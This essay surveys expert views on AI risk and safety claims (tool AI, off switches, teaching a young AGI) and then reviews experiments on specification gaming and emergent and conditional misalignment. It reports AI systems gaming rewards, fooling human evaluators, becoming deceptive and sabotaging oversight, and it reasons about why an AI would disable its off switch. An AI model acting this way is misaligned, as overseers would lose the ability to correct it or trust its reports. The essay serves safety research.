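AI researchers know more about AI than most people do, but they also have more to lose if others decide that it is dangerous. One reader of Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI #2* imagined a researcher telling a journalist that nobody in the field was worried, showing off a dancing robot and asking for more money. IIIM, a research institute in Iceland, had a similar incentive when it publicised Kruel's interviews with John Laird and its own founder, Kristinn Thórisson, who both build general systems. It told readers in *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI* that the interviews had helped dispel concerns about AI. The surveyors may have interests too. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, also wrote *Let's think about slowing down AI*, and respondents who knew this may have guessed what she hoped to find.

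Demski was unusually frank about his own bias. Some years before the interview he had asked Yudkowsky about working together, and Yudkowsky wanted to know whether Demski would publish the correct logic for an AI if he found it. Demski said yes, so the collaboration ended. He then tried to calculate whether it was rational for him to continue his research, and the numbers came out just barely in favour. For Kruel he made a new estimate by listing five conditions for a disaster and multiplying their probabilities:

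0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00045.

He raised this to 0.001 to allow for disasters he hadn't described. But he wondered whether he had found so many reasons for a low figure because he had been looking for them. Yudkowsky's objection to long chains of conditions applies here too.

Working on AGI may also distort people's estimates of when it will arrive. A commenter on the Schmidhuber interview recalled a survey at an AGI conference where most predicted dates fell within the respondents' own careers, with a sharp drop after that. He suspected that many respondents thought their own approach had a good chance of working and that nobody else would succeed if it failed. Another commenter replied that people who study AGI more closely tend to expect it sooner, even when they hope it is far off. Both effects may be real, and Kruel's interviews can't separate them.

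Some researchers doubted that their expertise covered the questions. One declined to answer Kruel because he thought only well-informed people should give probabilities and didn't consider himself well informed. An engineer who has built a medical diagnosis program knows a great deal about why that program fails, but neither she nor anyone else has experience of a program that can redesign itself. Her knowledge is still relevant if the program's successors use the same methods, and Legg and Nilsson hoped to find out whether they would. If the methods are different, her confidence or alarm may be little better than an outsider's.

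Researchers disagree even about whether the AI they were predicting has arrived. Hector Levesque, a Canadian expert on representing knowledge in computers, told Kruel that he would expect human-level AI within five years of a machine that could read as well as a ten-year-old. Language models have since passed most reading tests at that level. In the Cybernews poll, 22% of researchers thought AGI already existed, while 52% thought it still required a fundamental breakthrough.

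## Assessments of particular designs: claims that a system was safe

Researchers who answered surveys were mostly judging AI in general, but people also made claims about particular designs, which outsiders could check more closely by examining the parts. Those who thought a system was safe usually gave one of six reasons: it worked in only one domain, it only gave advice, people could switch it off, it would start weak and learn good behaviour, it had behaved well so far, or ordinary engineering could deal with whatever went wrong. Each is a good reason to trust some systems, but people disagreed about whether it would still be a good reason once the system became more capable.

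### Systems that work in one domain

Ben Goertzel wrote in May 2002 that the AI programs then in practical use were too primitive for their morality to be a serious issue. They lacked autonomy and affected the world only through what people did with them. If somebody used one for an immoral purpose, that person was to blame. Goertzel expected this to change once AGI existed.

He was largely right about the programs of 2002. A chess program can't hurt anybody because it has no information about people and can only choose moves, not because its goals are good. If somebody gave a more general system the same goal of winning at chess, along with an understanding of people and control of a bank account, it might study openings or it might bribe its opponents, and the old program's record wouldn't help us predict which.

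People can learn very little about a more general successor from the safety of a narrow program, but their ignorance doesn't show that the successor will be dangerous. Similarly, a man who has spent the past year in prison hasn't robbed a bank in that time. That record is no reason to trust him once he is free, but it isn't evidence that he is planning a robbery either. Anyone who thinks the successor will be dangerous needs a separate argument, such as the one about competition for resources.

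It can also be hard to tell when a system has stopped being narrow. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) drew its examples from OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that the Singularity Institute had helped to found. OpenCog's learning modules could also work separately as narrow programs. Goertzel and Pitt reported that about a dozen AGI experts had met at a workshop, largely to devise tests for progress towards AGI, but couldn't agree on any definite ones. They concluded that no government could ban AGI without also banning useful narrow AI, since nobody could say how clever a call-centre chatbot or a cleaning robot had to be before it counted as a step towards AGI. The same difficulty weakens any claim that a system is safe because it is narrow, since its builders may go on relying on that claim after it has stopped being true.

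Drexler thought people could have all the benefits of general AI without building a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited job. Suppose a city wants a new hospital. One service draws up designs, another estimates their cost, another checks them for fire safety, and people choose among the results. Each service stops when its job is finished, and none has goals for the city's future. Together, the services could do anything a general AI could, including developing new services.

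Builders can apply Drexler's model by limiting each task and using separate systems to check one another's work. But the model depends on people continuing to build AI this way. Somebody could add a program that plans towards its own goal, sends jobs to all the services and acts on the results without human approval. Drexler answered that people would by then have very capable services to help them contain such a program, which is a reasonable hope if the services come first. So far, developers have made most progress with single models that can do many jobs, rather than with large collections of specialised ones, although customers often use these models for limited tasks of the kind Drexler described.

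### Systems that only give advice

Holden Karnofsky thought the Singularity Institute was overlooking a safer kind of AI. In 2011 he discussed it with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had co-founded Skype. *Phone conversation* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) is an edited record of their call and the emails that followed. Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which finds and displays a route but leaves the driving to the driver. He imagined an AGI that worked the same way and wrote a few lines of mock code for it. The program works out what the user wants, then predicts the outcome of each action in a list and scores how well that outcome suits the user. It displays the highest-scoring action and its likely consequences, but never carries out any action itself.

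Karnofsky thought that only the prediction step would need to go beyond what people and computers could already do. He expected somebody to discover how the human brain turns information into predictions and then run the same method on better hardware. He called the result enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, perhaps including control of the world. But he thought it would be safe in the hands of a well-meaning user who accepted checks on their power, and that research on friendliness would do nothing to stop a malicious user.

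Tallinn thought this machine had to be either a narrow AI, safe only because it was well below human level at something crucial, such as programming or predicting people, or a fully general question-answerer that looked safe because Karnofsky was imagining it working on narrow problems. Somebody could turn a general question-answerer into an agent by adding a very simple "master" program. Tallinn's example was a program that repeatedly asks which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends it. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably possible, but he didn't think the owner would want to do anything like it. He thought a greedy owner would ask for weapons and keep control, and would have no reason to let the machine rewrite itself and act freely.

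Karnofsky (2012) put the argument to a wider audience in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. In a passage that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he pointed out that Google Maps plans routes far better than he does without having a "utility" that it tries to maximise. He also distinguished his idea from putting an AI in a box. Boxing is meant to restrain an AI with dangerous goals, and he thought a tool would have none. Muehlhauser read a draft and conceded that the institute had never answered this point in clear writing.

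Yudkowsky (2012) then answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He first objected that the mock code checks every possible action, which no real program could do. Even route planners take shortcuts, and a program for general problems would have to invent new methods as it went along. His example was Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians and programmers took about 30 years to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves, and they did it by inventing a program that works quite differently from a human brain. An AI that plans better than humanity would need to do that kind of research, so copying the brain's prediction method onto faster hardware would not be enough.

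He also thought the display step was much harder than it sounded. If Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a cancer cure, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. Programmers might therefore tell the tool to prefer plans whose consequences the user will understand correctly. A reader suggested a case in which this goes wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, the tool replies that he will soon die whatever he does, and he kills himself. This outcome meets the tool's criteria because the disease is gone at no cost and the prediction was accurate.

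A tool that chooses its words for their effect on the user is already partly an agent, acting through the user. In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky tried to avoid this problem by proposing that the tool display its plans by a fixed method that pursues no goal. He based the proposal on AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Karnofsky wanted a version that would only print its plan and answer questions about it. People would examine the plan, adjust the program if the plan looked destructive, carry out the plan by other means if it looked good, and repeat. He argued that this would be better than working out a theory of friendliness before anyone had a working AGI, because people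 could learn from experiments.

Yudkowsky answered that AIXI can aim only at patterns in its own input. Somebody who wants it to cure a patient has to describe the cure as a pattern, such as a healthy face on a camera. AIXI's best plan might then be to tamper with the camera. Nobody can fix this by looking inside AIXI for its representation of a patient, since it combines vast numbers of programs that may each model the world differently. Nobody knew how to give this type of program even a very simple goal in a very simple outside world.

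This is a serious problem with AIXI, but it affects the agent as much as the tool. Karnofsky's procedure at least gives people a chance to notice that a plan involves tampering with a camera before anyone carries it out. One commenter on Karnofsky's article thought tools were nearly as hard to get right as agents, but still didn't want "to completely deny the existence of a safety differential". Yudkowsky admitted he hadn't made much progress in saying exactly what people gain by approving an AI's plans.

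The benefit of human approval depends on how many bad plans reviewers catch. Suppose that 10 plans in every 1,000 would lead to disaster. If reviewers catch nine of them, people will carry out only one. But a program that searches for plans people will approve may find bad plans whose faults are hard to see. If reviewers catch only one in ten of those, nine disasters remain. Human approval is therefore much more valuable when people understand the plans than when they have to take them on trust.

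Karnofsky was less successful at predicting how people would build and use AI. He found it hard to imagine anyone producing an AGI by trial and error, and pointed out that people had made computers superhuman at chess by writing the right method themselves. Six years later AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules. He also expected most AI to remain advisory. Yudkowsky replied that cars adjust their own fuel mixture and trading programs buy shares within microseconds, because asking a person first wasn't worth the trouble. A system administrator commented on Karnofsky's article that he writes a program to answer a question, then lets it act with as little human input as possible once its answers prove reliable. Even after long experience, his programs still surprised him. AI companies later did much the same with language models, first selling chatbots that answered questions and then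 letting the models run code and use websites.

### Systems that people can switch off

Uther, one of the researchers Kruel interviewed, thought an off switch would solve most problems with AI. Tallinn wanted researchers to develop "tripwires" that an AGI could not detect and that would automatically shut it down if its behaviour went outside expected limits.

That condition matters because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on. Suppose an AI gets 100 points for finishing a task and none if somebody switches it off first. If it thinks there is a 20% chance of that, its expected score is 80. Disabling the switch would raise this to 100, so even an AI with no fear of death will do it if the effort lowers its score by less than 20 points. Goertzel doubted arguments like this, which hold that AIs with very different goals will all seek to survive and gather resources. In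 *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser agreed that the future was unlikely to contain many separate AGIs competing for resources, but said that the argument had never required this. The example of the switch supports him, since it involves only one AI.

The example assumes that the AI knows about the switch, can reach it and plans ahead. A chess program does none of these things, so an off switch is an excellent safeguard for it. With a more capable system, programmers could try to remove the motive to disable the switch. Whenever somebody switched the system off, they would give it exactly the score it expected to get by continuing. A lower score would leave it with a reason to disable the switch, and a higher one would give it a reason to get itself switched off. Even with the right score, the AI would have no reason to repair a broken switch.

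An off switch also helps only if somebody decides to use it in time. A trading program can lose a fortune before anyone notices, and a hospital that relies on an AI to run its equipment may be unable to switch the AI off without harming patients.

### Systems that start weak and can be taught

In *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), Bieger, Thórisson and Wang argued that nobody could guarantee the safety of an AGI before one existed. They thought, as Wang had told Kruel, that experience shapes an AI's behaviour, so even people with its complete source code couldn't predict what it would do years later in an unfamiliar environment. But they expected the first AGI to begin like a baby, with hardly any knowledge and only the resources that people gave it. At that stage it couldn't charm the people confining it or hide its intelligence. While it was weak, its builders could confine it, reset it and watch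 for signs that it was rapidly improving itself or learning about warfare. They could also teach it the value of relationships and peaceful ways of achieving its goals, and let it develop only as far as they were comfortable with.

Bieger and colleagues also doubted that a real AGI would choose to attack humanity, because it would have limited time and many goals and might see people as partners. If it considered an attack, it would know that it might fail and that a more powerful AI might be waiting to stop it.

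Bieger and colleagues were right that many arguments for danger assume a superintelligence from the start. Their plan is weaker once the baby AGI begins to develop. They reasoned that people would have an opportunity to intervene, because even the most extreme predictions don't have an AI going from harmless to deadly in a single step. But people also have to recognise the opportunity. Suppose builders test an AGI every month, it becomes able to deceive them in the ninth month, and it becomes dangerous in the twelfth. They will have several more chances to stop it after the ninth month, but the test results may all be misleading by then. Bieger and colleagues also mentioned that the early stage could end quickly if an AGI learned to read and had access to the internet, because it could then acquire enormous amounts of knowledge. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of internet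 text before anyone trains them to behave well, so their builders never get to teach good behaviour to a system that still knows very little.

Wang had discussed similar ideas with Muehlhauser in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012). Muehlhauser suggested that people who cared about humanity should want to speed up safety research and slow down work on capability, so that safe AGI came first. Wang's answer was again education, though he said that "even that cannot guarantee safety". One reader of the exchange saw a huge rift between the two sides. The reader wrote that researchers who try to reproduce the methods of the brain find it obvious that an AGI will start out like a human child, whereas the institute had a very different machine in mind.

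Goertzel and Pitt proposed the most detailed programme of education. They too thought a guarantee was impossible, and aimed only to improve the odds. Five of their nine proposals were to give an AGI the ability to learn ethics, teach it in stages, give it stable goals, keep people closely involved while it first improves itself, and connect it to the world's people and information. The other four were to help people with opposing views agree on values, build a community of AGIs that can correct one another, develop ethical theory alongside the software, and start soon. They wanted to start while computers were weaker because AGI projects would then move more slowly, giving ethical theory more time to keep up.

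Goertzel and Pitt planned to try out the teaching on OpenCog characters in video games. A human player would act as teacher, rewarding or scolding the character and explaining why. The character would also watch how the teacher treated others, remember what had happened, and compare new situations with old ones. Its initial goals would bias it towards seeking the teacher's approval. Its other goals were simple, such as keeping up its energy, reducing uncertainty and finding company. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that they hadn't chosen these to make it friendly and were still trying to find out how such goals interact.

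A character that seeks approval will learn good behaviour from a teacher who sees everything it does. If it can act unseen or easily fool the teacher, it may learn to please the teacher instead. Explanations would help, as would the freedom to question a teacher who breaks his own rules, which Goertzel and Pitt also wanted. They acknowledged the limits of their other safeguards. For example, a community of AGIs could do nothing about a member that suddenly became much more powerful than the rest while its ethics changed.

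People who thought it important to educate an AGI disagreed about how to do it. Goertzel and Pitt wanted the AGI to have rich contact with people and the internet while it improved itself, and called this almost the opposite of keeping it in a box. Bieger and colleagues would have kept it off the internet to prevent sudden growth. No experiment had shown which approach was safer.

### Systems that have behaved well so far

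Karnofsky's procedure for testing a tool ended with the suggestion that more automation might be called for once the AI had reliably produced safe plans. Employers treat new staff in much the same way, and this approach is sensible as long as future work resembles past work.

Critics often illustrate what can go wrong with the story of a neural network that was trained to recognize tanks but learned to recognize the weather instead. The story is too poorly documented to count as an experiment. People who tell it seldom name the researchers or cite a report, and they disagree about details such as whether the network learned the weather or the time of day.

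The reasoning doesn't depend on the story, however. If tanks and clouds always appear together in the test photographs, a perfect score can't show which one a network is detecting, but a photograph of a tank in sunshine could. Testers should therefore ask what else was true every time a system behaved well. In Karnofsky's procedure, people had checked every plan before anyone carried it out. More automation would remove that check, so the system's earlier record would be a poor reason to automate further.

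Some difference always exists between a system's last test and its next use, so a critic who treats every difference as a reason to distrust the system's record will never accept any evidence. It is fair to ask why a particular difference should matter. For example, a change in cloud cover could plausibly affect a network that sorts photographs, and removing human checks could plausibly affect a system that learned under them.

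### Systems that ordinary engineering can make safe

Some people thought that familiar methods were enough. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Problems* (2023), an essay on the website of KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, proposes "rather easy solutions for the urgent safety problems". One is usability research, the study of how to design systems that people can operate without making mistakes. Another is the virtual machine, an established technique for isolating a program by running it inside a simulated computer. The essay suggests that computers would have enough power for this if companies used less of it to track people.

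The essay's advice is sensible for the urgent problems it covers, which are crime, deception and insecure systems. A medical program that confuses doctors needs a clearer screen rather than a theory of friendliness. The essay describes machines that far surpass people as probably possible but "certainly not near", so it doesn't claim that virtual machines would contain a superintelligence.

Anyone who claimed that a virtual machine made a system safe would have to address two weaknesses. A virtual machine can stop a program from deleting files, but it can't stop a user from reading the program's advice and acting on it. It is also software, so it may have security flaws. An ordinary faulty program will probably never find them, but a system that is good at breaking into computers might. This is no longer a remote worry, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in 2026.

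A related defence is that an AI with badly designed goals would never work well enough to be dangerous, because faulty software usually just fails to do its job. But many faults leave a program working. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program writes more data than fits in the space set aside for it. A useful program can contain this fault for years before an attacker exploits it, and companies release such programs because they work. Engineers have learned to find and repair buffer overflows, which is a point in favour of ordinary engineering, but they were able to learn because the world survived the early break-ins.

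### Who had to prove what

Tallinn told Karnofsky that because human intelligence had already transformed the planet, the institute's critics should have to show why work on AI safety couldn't be useful. He put the probability of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei, who took part in the call, thought the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they probably wouldn't apply to what happened. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look quite different from what people expected, and their attempts to defuse it might set it off.

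Karnofsky wanted evidence that the institute was competent. He suggested that if it had special insight into AI, it should be able to produce something commercially useful along the way, such as better speech recognition. Tallinn replied that this was like demanding that the cure for a fatal illness also have another use. Karnofsky's test was too narrow, because a discovery about safety might have no commercial value. But without any test, donors would have no way to tell a useful discovery from a useless one.

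The burden of proof depends on what someone is asking for. A builder who wants to run a powerful new system should have to show that it is safe enough, because other people will share the risk. Someone who wants everyone else to stop building should have to show that the danger is real. Tallinn had a good argument that AGI might be dangerous, but it didn't show that the institute's work would help. Goertzel and Pitt accepted that AGI carried a risk nobody could remove but still wanted to develop it sooner, so they needed to show that doing so would make it safer. They offered a plausible argument but no measurements.

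Both sides also made confident judgements about machines they couldn't describe. Karnofsky put the chance of an outcome as bad as an unfriendly AI would bring at more than 90%, even if experts had proved the AI Friendly and checked the proof. Yudkowsky answered that human wishes are complicated but not infinitely so, and asked how Karnofsky could know in advance what all those experts would miss. That is a good question to ask anyone who is nearly certain that a design will fail.

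Critics could analyze a design more precisely when it was precisely specified. Hutter had defined AIXI in exact mathematics, and people at the institute worked out that it would try to seize control of its own reward. According to Yudkowsky, Hutter came to agree. But nobody can build AIXI as defined, because it would need unlimited computing power. Critics understood less about the systems people were building. OpenCog, for example, had many interacting parts, and even its builders didn't know how its goals would combine. Wang and Yudkowsky each made a fair complaint. Wang said the institute didn't have the right idea of how an AGI would work and so was unlikely to find out how to make one safe. Yudkowsky said builders described their safeguards in reassuring English that nobody could check.

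### How to examine a safety claim

In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Readers can examine much less formal claims in the same way, such as a hypothetical claim that an OpenCog character in a video game is safe.

The safety claim covers one version of the program, in one game, with a human player as its teacher. It doesn't cover the same software in a robot, although Goertzel and Pitt were working on robots too.

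The character is safe almost entirely because it lacks power and can do nothing worse than annoy other players. Its goals contribute very little to its safety, since nobody chose them to make it friendly. Control of a robot body would remove the protection that its lack of power provides, and so might a connection to the internet, which Goertzel and Pitt eventually wanted an AGI to have.

The next question is whether anyone has looked for evidence against the claim. Testers could leave the character alone with a weaker one and see whether the stronger character behaves as well as it does when its teacher is watching. If it doesn't, it has probably learned to please the teacher. Ideally, the testers would be glad to find a fault. OpenCog's code is public, so outsiders could run such a test without the builders' permission.

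Finally, the evidence needed for a safety claim depends on what would happen if the claim were wrong. In the game, somebody would restart the program, so it is reasonable to run it without any proof that it is friendly. A robot might injure someone, so its builders would need physical limits on its strength and trials away from the public. If a later version could copy itself across the internet, there might be no way to restart it, and years of good behaviour in the game would be a very poor reason to switch it on.

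## Experiments and incidents: what working systems show

Most of the machines in this dispute were imaginary or unfinished when people argued about them. Researchers have since tested some of the claims on working systems. None of these systems rewrites its own goals in the way Yudkowsky imagined, so applying the results to a self-modifying AGI requires further argument.

### Systems that met the letter of a goal

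Even a program with a simple task may not do what its makers intended, though people who saw no danger in narrow AI often assumed it would. In 2017, researchers tried to teach a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm wasn't touching the block. Stacking the block would have raised that face, but the arm learned to flip the block upside down, which also raises it and is much easier.

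Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, include the flipped Lego block among around 60 cases they had collected in which a program met its goal as literally stated without achieving the intended purpose. They note that a fuller statement of the goal would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are obvious to anyone who has seen the flipped block, but the designers had not thought to include them.

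In a 2016 case, a program learned to play a boat-racing game called Coast Runners. Its makers wanted it to finish the race quickly and gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Designers can avoid this particular fault by rewarding progress and taking the reward back when the boat loses progress. If the boat gained 10 points for entering a stretch of the course and lost 10 for leaving it backwards, a full circle would earn nothing.

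Asking people to judge the results doesn't always help. In another experiment, human evaluators watched a simulated hand through a camera and rewarded it when it seemed to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. Yudkowsky had warned Karnofsky that an AI might tamper with a camera instead of curing a patient. The program in this experiment was very simple and had no understanding of cameras or people, but it found a similar trick by trial and error.

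These cases refute the claim that narrow systems always do what their makers intend, but they don't show how often such systems fail. Krakovna's list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, includes only clear cases of programs exploiting badly stated goals, and nobody kept a comparable list of programs that worked as planned. The failures were also easy to correct, since anyone watching the boat could see it wasn't racing.

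The collection is more worrying because it suggests that a goal stated well enough for one generation of systems may be too loose for the next. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, leaving the poorer one closer to what the designer wanted. The same inventiveness can be welcome, as when the program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in the second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a move that turned out to be pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues say they have no objective way to separate the good surprises from the bad ones.

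Unlike the Lego arm, a self-modifying AGI could probably change the record of its own goal or reward, which Krakovna and colleagues discuss as a possible danger for any system that acts in the real world. It would also know what its makers had meant. The arm did not know that anyone wanted a tower, so we can learn little from its behaviour about a machine that knows what its makers want and has to "decide" whether that matters.

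### Training on one task that changed the rest

Another common assumption is that training a system on a narrow task changes little beyond how it does that task. If so, a developer who trained a model to write better code would have no reason to recheck how it treats people.

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported an experiment that strongly contradicted this assumption. They took GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model already trained to behave well, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a small set of 6,000 new examples. Each example contained a request for help with a program and an answer whose code had a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws.

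The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. Some of its answers praised Nazis, recommended violence or gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called the effect "emergent misalignment". They also trained one comparison model on secure code and another on the same flawed code, but with requests that openly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned in their tests, so the flawed code alone didn't seem to explain the change. The researchers suggested that it mattered whether a well-meaning assistant could plausibly have written the training answers.

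Researchers at OpenAI soon found the effect with other kinds of training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Bad advice on every subject caused more misalignment than insecure code, and subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than obviously absurd advice. Rewarding wrong answers through reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a score for its answers instead of examples to copy, also produced broad misalignment. But a model rewarded for exploiting loopholes in real programming tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight without becoming broadly malicious, so not every kind of bad training produces the effect.

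Wang and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model by breaking its internal activity into many separate patterns and comparing them before and after the training. One pattern, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. This suggests that the model had already learned what a malicious character is like, and that bad examples in one subject pushed it towards behaving like one.

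Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, proposed instead that narrow training wears away the model's earlier safety training. The OpenAI experiments are some evidence against this as a full explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated their tests on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports another suggestion, that general bad behavior is an easier and more stable result of training than bad behavior in only one area.

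Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment by training the model on just 200 good examples. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that this kind of treatment can hide the problem from standard tests. They trained models on flawed code and ordinary helpful conversations, either mixed together or one after the other. They then asked the usual questions twice, once plainly and once with some feature of the bad training data in the prompt, such as an instruction to format the answer as code.

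| Model and training | Misaligned answers to plain questions | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% flawed code | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% flawed code | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% flawed code | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% flawed code | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, flawed code, then 10,000 good examples | almost none | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, flawed code requested for teaching | almost none | 7.1% |

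The last row concerns one of the comparison models from 2025, which had looked safe. A newer model trained on the same data was safe only when the questions didn't resemble that data. The second-to-last row is more encouraging, since a large amount of good training left very little misalignment even when the cue was present.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes that contained poison only if the dish was fish. One of these models gave no misaligned answers when asked about a boring road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked about a boring fishing trip. A developer who didn't know about the recipes would have had no reason to ask about fish.

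Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained one model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then to resist further corruption. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could corrupt the model again. They still reproduced emergent misalignment, so their result mainly casts doubt on quick cures and on explanations that ignore superficial features of the data such as length.

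The size of the effect also varies enormously between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight freely available models on 13 sets of data known to cause it, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after. They express each change as a share of the room a model had left to get worse. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before training and *r*′ the rate afterwards, the score is

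(*r*′ − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*).

A model that deceives in 60% of test cases before training and 77% afterwards scores 0.425, because its rate rose by 17 of the 40 percentage points possible. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, the models' scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear relation to model size. The training method reached only part of the lowest-scoring model because of its unusual structure, which may explain its score. The highest-scoring model also lost some general ability, so a few of its bad answers may have been simple mistakes.

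Across the eight models, insecure code caused no misaligned answers to the eight questions researchers usually ask, although it increased discrimination. Domingues and colleagues conclude that a single misalignment rate measures the overall size of the change fairly well but often doesn't show which behaviours changed. Two models with the same rate can differ greatly in how often they deceive.

These experiments bear on the calculation about an AI that changes itself a million times. One reason for optimism was that most of those changes might be unable to affect the AI's goals. In some language models, however, training meant to change only their answers to programming questions also changed how they behaved towards people. If an AGI worked in a similar way, it would be much harder to tell which of its changes were harmless. But people deliberately trained these models on bad examples, and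 the models did not choose that training. An AI that was trying to keep its goals might choose its changes more carefully and check the results. If it edited its own code rather than learning from examples, the effect might not occur at all.

### Knowing what people value

The early case for Friendly AI relied heavily on the complexity of human values. Yudkowsky illustrated this complexity with a story about a man whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The man wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the wish comes true in a way that harms her. His wish left out that he wanted her alive and unhurt, and a complete wish would also have to include everything else he cares about.

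Language models now handle requests such as "get my mother out of the fire" well, and won't suggest throwing her from a window to increase her distance from the flames. Some people took this as proof that the Singularity Institute had been wrong. The institute's defenders replied that it had never doubted that a clever machine would understand people, and had worried instead that the machine wouldn't care about what they wanted.

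Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thinks this reply leaves something out. He distinguishes between (1) an AI understanding human values, (2) people being able to get reliable judgements from it, based on those values, about any outcome, and (3) the AI pursuing those values itself. The second requires more than the first, because an AI could understand values perfectly and still lie about them or say nothing. Barnett argues that the institute expected both the second and the third to be hard, and that GPT-4 had come close to achieving the second, with judgements about as good as an average person's.

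There is good evidence of what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expected. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". The following year he called a scene in Disney's *Fantasia* "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI. In the scene, Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a commenter's line that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to use language so well before it could match humans at science in general. The timing matters because an AI that understands people only once it is already dangerous is of little use to those trying to make it safe.

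Barnett seems to be mostly right about the history. The institute thought conveying human values would be harder than it turned out to be, at least for ordinary questions. The people who say the institute expected a superintelligence to misunderstand its instructions are wrong, as Barnett himself says.

But none of this shows that an AI will pursue the values it can describe. MIRI's research agenda had compared the problem to people's attitude to evolution. Sex is pleasurable because it led our ancestors to have children. People who learn this still use contraception, because understanding the process that made them doesn't make them share its "purpose". Soares has said that most of the alignment problem is directing a powerful mind at any goal at all, and that choosing the goal is a much smaller part.

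The experiments on emergent misalignment support that distinction. After training on a few thousand examples of bad code, a model that could give decent ethical advice recommended violence instead. Wang and colleagues rewarded models for bad answers, and some of those models referred in their reasoning to playing a "bad boy" character. They could evidently still represent the difference between good and bad conduct.

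Barnett suggests that people could use a later model's judgements as the goal of another AI, though he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. This would replace the hand-written goals that failed with Lego blocks and boats, but the simulated hand suggests a difficulty. A judge that is right about nearly all ordinary outcomes may still be wrong about a few strange ones, and a system that searches hard for approval will tend to find them. Barnett replies that it is unfair to ask for better than human judgement when the early essays set human judgement as the standard. That is a fair reply about the essays, but an engineer who wants to use the judgements would still have to know how accurate they remain when a much more capable system is trying to score well on them.

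GPT-4's common sense is also weak evidence about coherent extrapolated volition, the most distant part of the original plan. A model trained on existing human writing can describe what people tend to approve of now, but nobody can check its guesses about what they would think after further reflection, because no record of that exists.

### AI systems as safety researchers

Goertzel and other builders expected people to learn how to make AI safe while building it. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to hand most of the safety research to an AI. By 2026 there was a direct, though limited, test of whether AI systems could do some of this research.

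In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in other language models, most of them small. The faults included deceiving people under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, revealing private information and seeking unnecessary power. Two of the three researchers were working at Anthropic or had come through its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

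For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and write a short paper describing it before seeing any results. It then trained the faulty model for about half an hour and received a score. The agents could build on one another's results, but they were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour or use the test questions.

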